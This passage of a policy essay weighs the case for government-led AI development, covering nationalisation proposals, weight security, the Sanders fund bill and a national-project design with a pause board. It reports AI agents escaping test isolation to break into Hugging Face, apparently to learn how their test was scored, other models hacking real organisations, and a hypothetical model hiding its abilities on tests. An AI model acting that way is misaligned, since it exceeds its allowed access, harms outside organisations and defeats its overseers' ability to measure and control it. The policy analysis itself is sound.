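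Other advocates argue from ownership. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that the public should own AI because developers built it from the collective work of humanity. Even if true, this is a claim about who deserves the profits, and a government could satisfy it with a tax or a dividend while leaving the research in private hands. Schneier and Sanders (Nathan Sanders, not the senator) come closer to an argument about control in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They would turn the two companies into public laboratories under Congress, to make AI useful to society and abandon the goal of AGI, which they call fanciful. But they propose this only if the companies fail in the financial markets, and Anthropic's share sale has since succeeded.

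Developers who ask for a larger state role may also be looking for protection. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both want more government involvement, though neither mentions nationalisation. Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence-software company Palantir, told CNBC that such companies want the government to take over their legal liabilities, such as those for copyright infringement, and to secure their finances. Karp sells to governments and has interests of his own, but his charge shows why a company's endorsement is poor evidence that government control would serve the public.

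### Protecting the weights from foreign states

The security argument is that hostile states will try very hard to steal the weights of the most capable models and no company can stop them on its own, so the government must take charge.

The usual starting point is the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identified 38 ways of attacking a developer and estimated which of them each class of attacker could carry out, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defined five security levels. According to *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, a developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, one at level 3 can resist criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders, and one at level 5 can withstand a state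 that has made it a priority target. The speaker adds that developers do not publish their level.

Level 5 is extremely demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn it into a working standard, describes attackers with state infrastructure and expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art". A company cannot easily prepare for methods that only intelligence agencies know about, which is a good reason to think it needs their help.

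For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year investigating how far developers' security falls short. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and staff at the leading laboratories, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. In their earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one researcher said that colleagues had a running joke that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former OpenAI researcher guessed that the company understood the danger but expected a light punishment at most for poor security, whereas it would lose its power if it fell behind in the race.

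Harris and Harris also point out that the Chinese government may at any given time know more about OpenAI's advances than the American government does, because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not. They describe a possible outcome in which China watches an American laboratory approach superintelligence, copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the laboratory's remaining work, and gives the stolen technology to Chinese companies to finish.

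Readers cannot check most of this because the sources are anonymous and the published version has redactions. The public cases the brothers list, such as a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms, confirm that spies are interested in AI but do not show that anyone has copied the weights of a frontier model. The brothers also say most laboratories have improved their security somewhat since the earlier investigation. The evidence makes serious espionage likely, but applying "almost certainly" to every laboratory is the brothers' own judgement.

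A government project would inherit many of the same weaknesses. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese components, some of which an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage, and that factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. Moving this production to America would take years. They regard the many Chinese nationals at American laboratories as an insider risk, but a project that excluded them would lose a large share of its researchers. The brothers still think the project could go ahead, with precautions that involve hard trade-offs.

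Besides model weights, thieves could target "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind progress in AI, which RAND researchers examined in a later report. A developer can keep weights in a few guarded places, but its insights are much harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. That could justify the kind of vetting and monitoring that intelligence agencies impose on their staff, though even a state might struggle to keep the secrets for long.

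The security argument is weakest in its last step, because a government can protect a company without directing its research. An IFP essay by RAND report authors proposes a national effort to bring AI systems up to level 5. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired after he criticised its security in an internal memo, thinks that protection would turn into control. (According to Harris and Harris, he was fired for allegedly leaking sensitive information.) In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects adequate security to require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside facilities built for classified material, and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. A government that imposed all this would control much of the company's daily life, but it would not necessarily choose what the company builds, and that choice is what makes development government-led.

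### Slowing down for safety

Competing developers have a reason to cut safety work, because rivals may overtake a company that stops to test a model. A single project would have no domestic rivals, so it could wait. *Should we nationalize AI development*, an early version of this argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that the government create one autonomous agency and offer jobs to the researchers who lost theirs in the change, because "the point is to get everyone on the same team". Such an agency could spend more of its time on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and less on making the system more powerful.

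Developers' own appeals support the claim that they find it hard to slow down alone. Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down in September, and Pachocki wants limits that every developer would observe. OpenAI has called for an organisation that would enable the world to take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". However, OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models for eleven days that autumn without waiting for anybody else. A developer can evidently manage a short pause after an accident, but it would have to give up far more to pause for the months or years that safety research might need.

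Aschenbrenner makes the same argument with more attention to foreign rivals. He thinks America may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to do it. Regulation might be enough if progress were slow, but he expects AI to speed up its own development so much that the situation changes every week. He imagines a project whose safety measurements have become ambiguous. Its managers are considering delaying the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen their model's weights and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision, and doubts a group of start-ups could.

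His example also shows that a merger might achieve little. The managers in it already run a unified national project, but they are under as much pressure as any company because they still have a foreign state as a rival. In the same essay, the project's leader has the task of building AGI fast. Harris and Harris likewise want work on controlling AI balanced against "an imperative for speed". A commenter on the forum post objected that nationalisation could increase both investment and racing between nations, since the American government spent about $6 trillion a year and Google's parent company about $0.2 trillion. A single project can slow down if it has a comfortable lead or an agreement with its foreign rivals, but putting the government in charge doesn't guarantee either.

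A binding rule that held back all the competing companies together could in principle give them the same relief. This is closer to what the developers have asked for, and it would leave the government outside the projects it restrains. Aschenbrenner replies that a bureaucracy could not write and revise such rules quickly enough. That may be true of detailed technical standards, but it is less convincing for a simple order to stop, which a government can give to several companies almost as easily as to one.

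### Agents that escaped their tests

The fourth argument is that developers should not be in charge of systems they cannot contain within their own laboratories, and that they repeatedly failed to contain them in 2026. The main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of a large number of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had traced it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

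METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and found little sign that they were trying to steal the answers. On this account, nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, and the agents seriously undermined the company's claim to control them while pursuing something close to their assigned task.

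On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September, the same month as the escape that led to its eleven-day suspension, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. The failures involved two companies and several models, so one careless team cannot explain them all.

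These incidents are good evidence that developers do not reliably control their most capable systems, but much weaker evidence that a government would. A national project would probably hire the same researchers and use the same methods, and states have no better method of their own. Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident that a government project would be competent" to manage safety during rapid progress. Harris and Harris accept that nobody may be able to control superintelligence, in which case the sensible response would be to stop building it, whoever was in charge.

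A classified project might also make accidents harder to learn from. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack because the victim announced it and OpenAI allowed outsiders to investigate. Military officials might have kept both the attack and the investigation secret. The incidents do support giving an outside authority the power to demand reports and order a halt, since OpenAI took a week to recognise its own agents' work. A regulator could hold that power without running the laboratories.

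### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a state project

Most advocates argue that the government should take charge, but Aschenbrenner mainly claims that it will. In the fourth part of his book-length series of essays, published on 4 June 2024, he predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outperform people with doctorates in raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 and to earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027, frightening demonstrations, such as AI helping novices to make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, would change attitudes in Washington. Officials might also discover Chinese spies in the laboratories. Congress would then spend trillions on chips and electricity, the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would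 move to a secure site. He expected superintelligence by 2030.

Aschenbrenner bases the timing partly on the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority seemed worried, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than a tenth of national income. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the resulting committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner therefore expects the government to act late and clumsily, but on an enormous scale once officials are frightened.

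He wants the project partly because of the arguments about theft and safety, but he also has an argument about who should control superintelligence. He thinks that it will be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and that democracies have already decided that elected governments should control the military. The courts, the constitution and officers' readiness to refuse illegal orders have long restrained American governments, while AI companies' special governance arrangements, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He thinks the chief executive of a private laboratory with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government.

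The project could leave the laboratories in private ownership. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud-computing companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with the aircraft manufacturers Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He would require the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because most of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project and he does not want to repeat that. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed. He considers the project inevitable, but admits that its competence is uncertain and that it may not turn out well.

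As of late 2026, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, because the period he gave has only just begun. The technology has developed roughly as he expected. AI agents have hacked real organisations, though not the kind of critical system he had in mind, and officials talk about AI as a matter of national security. But the laboratories have not merged, Congress has not paid for a national project, and the Trump administration has encouraged developers to police themselves. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) questioned the assumptions behind the prediction of AGI by 2027. The political half of the forecast now looks at least as doubtful. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* (2026) says a government-led consortium might be unlikely even if the technology arrives.

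The closest a national government has come so far to taking charge of AI development was during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic early in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* (2026) reports that the journalist Kevin Roose worried people were watching "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. But the dispute was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use a finished product, and Hegseth did not ask to direct Anthropic's research.

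In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks that outright seizure is unlikely in most democracies but that nationalisation "has already begun". He counts subsidies, government purchases, export controls, shareholdings and national-security vetoes as nationalisation. That definition is broad enough to include how many governments have treated farms and aircraft factories for decades. These measures give the state more influence over AI companies and could prepare the way for something like Aschenbrenner's joint venture, but they fall well short of it while the companies still decide what to build.

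### Whether AI is more like electricity or the atomic bomb

In a July 2024 response to Aschenbrenner, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepted his main premises: investment in AI would grow enormously, this would be enough to produce AGI, and AGI would be essential to military competition. But he denied that a Manhattan Project would follow. Electricity is also immensely powerful and essential to every army, since factories need it to make tanks and missiles, yet private companies developed it and still produce much of it. The same is broadly true of steel, explosives and computing. Governments buy these things but often aren't the largest customer.

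According to Tabarrok, a government can protect a weapon by keeping only the last steps of its production secret. A foreign power with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. The government can therefore leave the earlier steps to an open market and avoid the great cost of taking over whole industries. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state supervises so much of the supply chain.

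The disagreement is about how much work it takes to turn a general AI model into a weapon. If a model can do almost anything on command as soon as it is trained, it resembles a finished bomb, and a government will want to lock it up. If it needs a lot of additional software and secret information, it is more like electricity, and the state can guard the additions. Tabarrok found support for the second view in Aschenbrenner's own essays, which describe models as "hobbled" until somebody gives them tools and context. On one software engineering test, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the problems alone and 14 to 23 per cent with additional software called scaffolding.

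Later events have weakened Tabarrok's position but not overturned it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no secret military information. A reader at an AI start-up had already objected to his essay that a few engineers there built effective scaffolding in a few months, so an enemy with stolen weights could do the same. For hacking, at least, the model itself seems to be the valuable and dangerous part. Yet millions of people use closely related models for ordinary work, and an army that wanted AI to plan a campaign would still have to supply its own intelligence and connect the model to its own equipment. Tabarrok's argument holds up better for those uses.

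His examples also leave out how some of the technologies began. Il Foglio recalls that the American defence department funded Silicon Valley in its early days, and Aschenbrenner lists radar, satellites and rockets among the inventions the state developed for military reasons before private firms found civilian uses. So governments have often led the first, dangerous stage of a technology and withdrawn later. They did not do so with electricity, so a state AI project is not inevitable, but it could still be likely.

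A government might take over the industry even if it had no need to. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that governments will want to control AGI to the extent that they believe in it. They already have broad laws on the export of military technology, and they readily pass new ones in a crisis. Short of a takeover, a government could leave ordinary models on the market and direct only the work on the most dangerous ones. Similarly, Boeing can sell airliners to anybody but stealth fighters only to the government. The division would be harder to draw for AI, because the same model can write one company's software and break into another's.

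## The forms that government leadership could take

Government leadership of AI development could range from holding a few shares in a company to running every large training project in the country. The table orders the main American proposals roughly from least to most state control. It lists ownership and control separately because a government can have one without the other.

| Form | Who owns the AI systems | Who decides on training and release | Who may use them | Law needed |
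|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small passive stake | Private shareholders and the state | The company | The company's customers | None for a simple deal; perhaps an act of Congress for a shared public fund |
| Golden share | Private shareholders | The company, subject to a state veto on named decisions | The company's customers, unless the veto covers release | An agreement with the company |
| Half ownership (the Sanders bill) | Private shareholders and a public fund, equally | The company, but a public commission could block it | The company's customers | An act of Congress |
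| Soft nationalisation | Private shareholders | The company, on conditions that officials set | For some models, only users whom officials approve | Mostly existing powers, some of them disputed |
| Public research programme | The state owns the data centres and some of the models | Officials, for the riskiest work | Government agencies and outside researchers | Funding from Congress, and a law to compel companies to take part |
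| Single national project | The state, or contractors working for it | The project's leaders and its safety board | Whoever the government allows | An act of Congress |

### Shares without control, and control without shares

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a 9.9 per cent stake, using grants and other support it had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel's filing described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights (Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*). The government can buy another 5 per cent if Intel loses majority control of its chip-making business, which gives it some influence over whether Intel gives up that control (Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*). Otherwise the government, though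 Intel's largest shareholder, has less say in the company than an ordinary investor with a board seat.

The U.S. Steel deal of the same year did the reverse. When Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company, the U.S. government obtained a "golden share", which gave it no equity but let it veto plant closures and other important decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the start of a very large training run, the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad. Kim reports in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some advocates want such shares to carry a veto for cases where public safety is at risk. The government could then stop a project but not direct one, because the company would still make all the proposals. It would also need bargaining power to obtain the share, which it had in the steel deal because it could have blocked the foreign takeover.

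OpenAI's own offer is closer to the Intel model. In early July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was discussing giving the government a 5 per cent stake, then worth about $42.6 billion. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) adds that the talks were at an early stage, that a deal might need an act of Congress, and that nobody knew whether the other companies supported the plan.

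Straight Arrow News stresses that OpenAI made the offer before the government asked for anything. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the offer as payment to a president who might otherwise attack the company. The order of events fits either account. OpenAI had argued for a public wealth fund in April, but Trump had been talking publicly about stakes in AI companies for almost a month when the 5 per cent figure appeared. Either way, a 5 per cent stake would give the public some of the profits but no obvious way to see, question or stop what OpenAI does.

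These deals have become common. At the start of December 2026, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cited a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy institute, and reported that the administration had acquired the stakes without congressional approval. The best known were in chips, steel and minerals. Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, which designs the chips that run most advanced AI, but The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* notes that the government has no unpaid grants to Nvidia to convert into shares, as it did with Intel.

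### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan on 18 June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares. The tax would apply to companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. According to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, "AI services" would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year.

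The companies would owe the tax 90 days after the bill became law, and a smaller company would owe it within 90 days of reaching the threshold. Each would have to hand over half of its outstanding equity "in exact proportion", according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. This appears to mean half of every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding a special class with extra votes. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI work, and the two parts could not then own each other, lend to each other or share directors.

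A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would include specialists in labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety, and no party could hold more than four seats. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

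How much this commission could control depends on whether it would get board seats as well as voting shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article published before the bill, Sanders promised the government voting shares and "equal representation on each company's board". The summary of the bill mentions the voting shares but not the board seats. The seats matter because shareholders elect directors and approve mergers but do not normally vote on whether to train a model. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, but it would need other shareholders' votes to pass anything. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, it would rarely have trouble finding them.

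The plan's two aims also conflict over time. The fund would pay out 5 per cent of its market value every year, partly in cheques to the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the payments would start at more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, for about 340 million people. But a fast-growing company usually spends its cash on growth and pays its shareholders little or nothing. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its shares every year, whatever their price. After ten years it would have about 60 per cent of its shares left, and its share of the votes would have fallen from half to roughly 30 per cent.

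Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, disputes Sanders's comparison of his fund with those of Norway and Alaska. He says those governments invested income from resources they already owned or controlled, whereas this fund would begin by taking private property, which might also breach the Takings Clause. Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the tax would handicap American companies and drive them abroad. The bill partly addresses this, since a company that moved would still owe the tax if it kept its management in the United States or most of the same shareholders. It does less to address the problem for a young company approaching $200 million in sales, whose owners would lose half their holding if it grew past that threshold.

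Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* objects more broadly that governments cannot tell which companies will matter. In the 2010s many people thought Facebook was too powerful to leave alone, but the share of American teenagers using it fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. The article argues that regulating Facebook as a utility might have made its dominance permanent. This is a good argument against protecting today's leaders from competition. It is weaker against Sanders's tax, which would apply to any company that grew large enough. It also does little to address the risk that a developer could do irreversible harm during a short period of dominance.

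Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it had not become law by December.

### Owner, customer and regulator at once

DeHaven's other objection applies to every shareholding, including the Republican ones. The federal government buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, and it can sue, prosecute or subsidise them. He told CBS News that if it also owns part of them, the referee has "a personal stake in the teams".

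If a regulator delayed a dangerous OpenAI model and the company's value fell by a tenth, a government holding 5 per cent would lose about $4.3 billion at the July valuation. A similar fall across every company in Sanders's fund would reduce the fund by roughly $700 billion and the annual payment by about $100 per person. Voters might forgive that to prevent a catastrophe, but the regulator would have to persuade them that one would otherwise have happened. The commission would face the same conflict, because the bill requires its seven members to promote both public safety and financial solvency.

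Kalash suspects that companies may welcome a small public stake for this reason. Giving up 1, 2 or 5 per cent could be cheaper than facing an antitrust case or a forced break-up, and a state that shares the profits may investigate less aggressively. He proposes a public fund independent of any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The law would cap or suspend the fund's votes, and the fund would either have no seats on company boards or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial task. Companies with public shareholders would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government purchasing and no automatic rescue if they failed.

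This would work well for sharing profits. But it removes the conflict by taking away the state's power as an owner, so a government that adopted it in full would not be leading AI development through its shares. It would have to rely on laws that apply to every company, as it does now. Anyone who wants public ownership in order to control developers needs another way to protect the regulator from the owner. The government would also still be a customer, and an army that depends on one company's model has a reason to keep that company in business whether or not the treasury holds its shares.

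### Contracts, orders and requests

A government can also gain control of private companies without buying them. In 2024 the research organisation Convergence Analysis described this approach in *Soft Nationalization*, a report by Cheng and Katzke. The state steadily attaches conditions to its contracts, imposes security rules on laboratories and acquires vetoes over particular decisions, while the companies keep their owners and most of their staff. The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* treats such measures as more realistic than a takeover, which its author thinks would be too clumsy if AGI arrives soon.

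In the United States, the strongest legal tool for government leadership of AI development is probably the Defense Production Act, which might let a government project deprive its private rivals of computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the result could be close to nationalisation, although no company would change owners.

The act works better for obtaining things than for directing research. An order for a certain number of chips is clear, and officials can check whether the supplier has delivered them. An order to invent a safer kind of AI would be vague, and officials could not check whether researchers had obeyed it. Reluctant researchers could do the work badly or resign. The plan to monopolise computing power would also harm the cloud companies' other customers, who would probably sue.

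Officials have already influenced who may use the most capable models. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners, a source told CNN. At the end of that month Anthropic said the government had lifted export controls on its most advanced models after negotiations. In both cases, as Ziady describes them, the government delayed a private product because of its capabilities. It did this without owning any part of either company or needing a new law.

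Requests can work because companies want contracts, permits and goodwill. In a hypothetical from the same forum post, two officials visit each laboratory to say that their superiors would like to follow its progress and that they hope the matter never has to become official. Nvidia is a real example of informal influence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026, and the board reinstated him after Trump intervened, according to reports cited by Hindustan Times. The government held no Nvidia shares at the time.

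The main advantage of this kind of control is speed, since an official can ask a company to delay a model within hours. But outsiders can't easily find out what the official asked for or why. A company that agrees has nothing to challenge in court, and Congress may never hear about the request. Soft nationalisation could therefore make developers answerable to the president's staff but less answerable to everyone else.

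### Public laboratories and data centres

The state could build its own AI facilities alongside the private ones. President Trump took a step in this direction in November 2025, when his executive order on the Genesis Mission directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform for training scientific AI models. He did not need a new law because the government already ran the laboratories, though their budgets still depend on Congress. The order aimed to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, and did not put the department in charge of the companies' frontier models.

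Samuel Hammond's plan of May 2023 would have done that for the most dangerous work. He proposed a joint venture between the government and the leading developers, under the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, and wanted the companies compelled to join. It would have five tasks:

- getting the companies to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules;
- building secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks;
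- requiring joint safety research, and moving risky training into those data centres;
- giving academics access to large models so that they could study how they work;
- training models for the government's own use, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

Hammond sorted research into three levels of risk, as biologists do with laboratories. At the green level, companies could extend existing models and sell products without interference. At the orange level, which included models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, they would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights secret. At the red level, they could carry out the largest training runs only in the government's data centres, under official supervision.

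Hammond wanted the government to spend billions of dollars on AI models far larger than any company could justify commercially, rather than slow AI down. Researchers would deliberately train some of these models to misbehave. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) argues that building them is the only way to learn what such models can do years before companies find them worth building. Hammond admitted that a test might accidentally produce a superintelligence, but he preferred to find that out under controlled conditions.

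That argument relies on isolation working, and OpenAI's failures to contain its models in 2026 are discouraging. A data centre with no physical connection to the internet would be harder to escape, but a model inside it could still deceive or persuade the people running the tests. The fixed levels are also outdated. By 2026 many ordinary commercial models were well beyond GPT-4, so applying the levels literally would have put much of the industry under audit. Hammond said that officials would have to keep moving the boundaries as methods changed, which is a difficult and never-ending job.

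Kim offers the Tennessee Valley Authority as an older model for public facilities. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford bid for the government's factories and a lease of its dam at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee River. Congress turned him down and later put the region's hydroelectric power under the Authority, a public body. Some advocates now want the government to play a larger part in managing computing capacity, electricity and data, along with AI models for nuclear fusion, code-breaking and defence. A public body that managed these would, like the Authority, supply something private companies depend on, and could attach conditions to it.

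Other governments are mostly working at this level too. Kalash describes India as paying for computing power to help domestic AI companies, and the state may reportedly take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. The European Union is raising money for large public-private computing centres that it calls AI factories and gigafactories. The Gulf states invest through their sovereign wealth funds, so the state is often the main owner from the start. China treats AI infrastructure as an industrial and geopolitical project, and its ruling party has less need to own private companies because it can give them orders. None of these is a single national project to build AGI, though outsiders would find it hardest to detect the start of one in China.

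### A single national project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended such a project, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. Even under this program, private contractors might therefore own much of the equipment, as in Aschenbrenner's joint venture. Congress had not created the program by December 2026.

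The Commission's recommendation covers how to go faster but includes little about when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse addresses when to stop in much more detail than anyone else. She takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea, and asks how to make one less dangerous if it happens. She announces four priorities but gives only three: find out how hard it is to align AI that is more capable than people, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what to do after AGI arrives. That plan should leave rival states their sovereignty and give them no reason to retaliate, though she thinks this may be impossible.

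Seven features follow from these priorities. Four of them concern stopping in time:

- **Reporting.** Technical teams report on their models at regular intervals, whenever they increase the computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings go straight to the president. The model for this is an American intelligence system called CRITIC, which cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year.
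- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run briefly, and longer halts need approval from more senior people. The president can also order a halt.
- **A board.** Civilian experts decide whether a large run may begin and whether the project may use the resulting model internally.
- **Auditors and risk monitors.** One team checks whether the project follows its own rules. Another only estimates the risk, so that the people who want to continue do not also calculate the danger.

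The other three deal with rivals and with AI that does research. A division for geopolitics tracks foreign progress and prepares for crises, including an attempted coup by people inside the project. A separate laboratory develops ways to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. A research plan limits how much the project may let AI speed up its own development. She reasons that if AI made the work 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to supervise it.

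The board is the most unusual part. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give her board the power to refuse. It would vote before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use, and before giving a model access to more systems. At each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Nuclear regulators already expect something similar of reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years.

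The team therefore has to stop unless it earns permission to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models far beyond today's, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. Her project would have nearly the opposite effect to the Commission's, although both would have the same legal form.

### A failed test with a rival close behind

Suppose the project is halfway through its largest training run. An engineer notices that the model does badly on hacking tests but well on similar tasks that don't look like tests, which suggests that it is hiding what it can do. She calls the one person on duty with the authority to stop the run. That person has had no contact with the model, so it has had no chance to persuade them. They stop the run. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the auditors and the risk monitors, who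 find it credible. Within a few more hours, it reaches the board and a senior official in the executive branch. A false alarm, or even deliberate sabotage, would have delayed the project by about an hour.

The technical team can't produce the safety case it now needs to resume training. Suppose the risk monitors put the chance of losing control at 2 per cent if training continues, far above the board's limit. If four of the board's five members must agree to resume, two can keep the run stopped.

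Suppose the geopolitics division reports that China is three months behind. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this division from the developers because developers would be tempted to exaggerate the threat in order to go faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. But even a correct estimate could influence the board, which is meant to judge only technical safety. She admits that there is no sharp line between safety and geopolitics, and that fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board's members tolerate.

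A board member could vote to resume without being reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that resuming carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a Chinese run would carry a 5 per cent risk because the Chinese team is less careful. If there is a 60 per cent chance that China will go ahead after America stops, then stopping carries a 3 per cent risk (0.6 × 5), which is worse than resuming. But the comparison understates the risk of resuming, because it assumes that an American success would prevent the Chinese run. And if diplomacy cut the chance of China going ahead to below 40 per cent, stopping would be the safer choice.

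The design's plan for a pause is meant to bring that number down. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally show evidence of the danger that China could verify, and propose a treaty against building such systems. Each country would want proof that the other had stopped. This is harder to check than compliance with a nuclear agreement, because an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but nothing physical in a data centre distinguishes a forbidden computation from a permitted one. Governments may need controls built into the chips. These are likely to take several years, according to a RAND study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites, though supporters of a more flexible design think they could have convincing prototypes in about 18 months.

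With a three-month lead, even 18 months is too long, so the verification laboratory has to start work when the project does. If it has not, and China refuses to stop without verification, the remaining features offer little help. The board's refusal would still be legally binding, and the president, who can halt a run alone, could not restart one alone. To resume, the president would have to replace the members who voted no or persuade Congress to remove the board's veto.

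## The case for several private developers under public oversight

In that example the state both runs the project and polices it. The third position separates those two jobs. Several private companies would compete to build advanced AI, and public bodies with no project of their own to defend would oversee them. Supporters of this position agree that developers must answer to someone, but disagree about whom. Some trust customers, rival companies and the ordinary courts to hold developers to account. Others want outsiders with legal authority to inspect the companies' work.

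Both views predate today's developers. Sotala and Yampolskiy list other proposals besides Hibbard's call for regulation. Richard Posner proposed a federal board that could forbid dangerous research, James Hughes proposed state agencies like those that regulate earlier technologies, and John McGinnis argued that the government should fund research on safe AGI instead of regulating it.

### Competition and ordinary law

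Adam Thierer argues for competition in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it in June, a week after Sanders proposed taking half of the largest AI companies and while Trump's officials were discussing smaller stakes. Thierer rejects both plans, along with profit-sharing "partnerships", because all of them are based on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

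Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which designs and companies will succeed. Markets reveal this by letting many people try, most of whom fail, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. Officials who co-owned the industry would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer expects them to protect what already exists until the market becomes a regulated monopoly.

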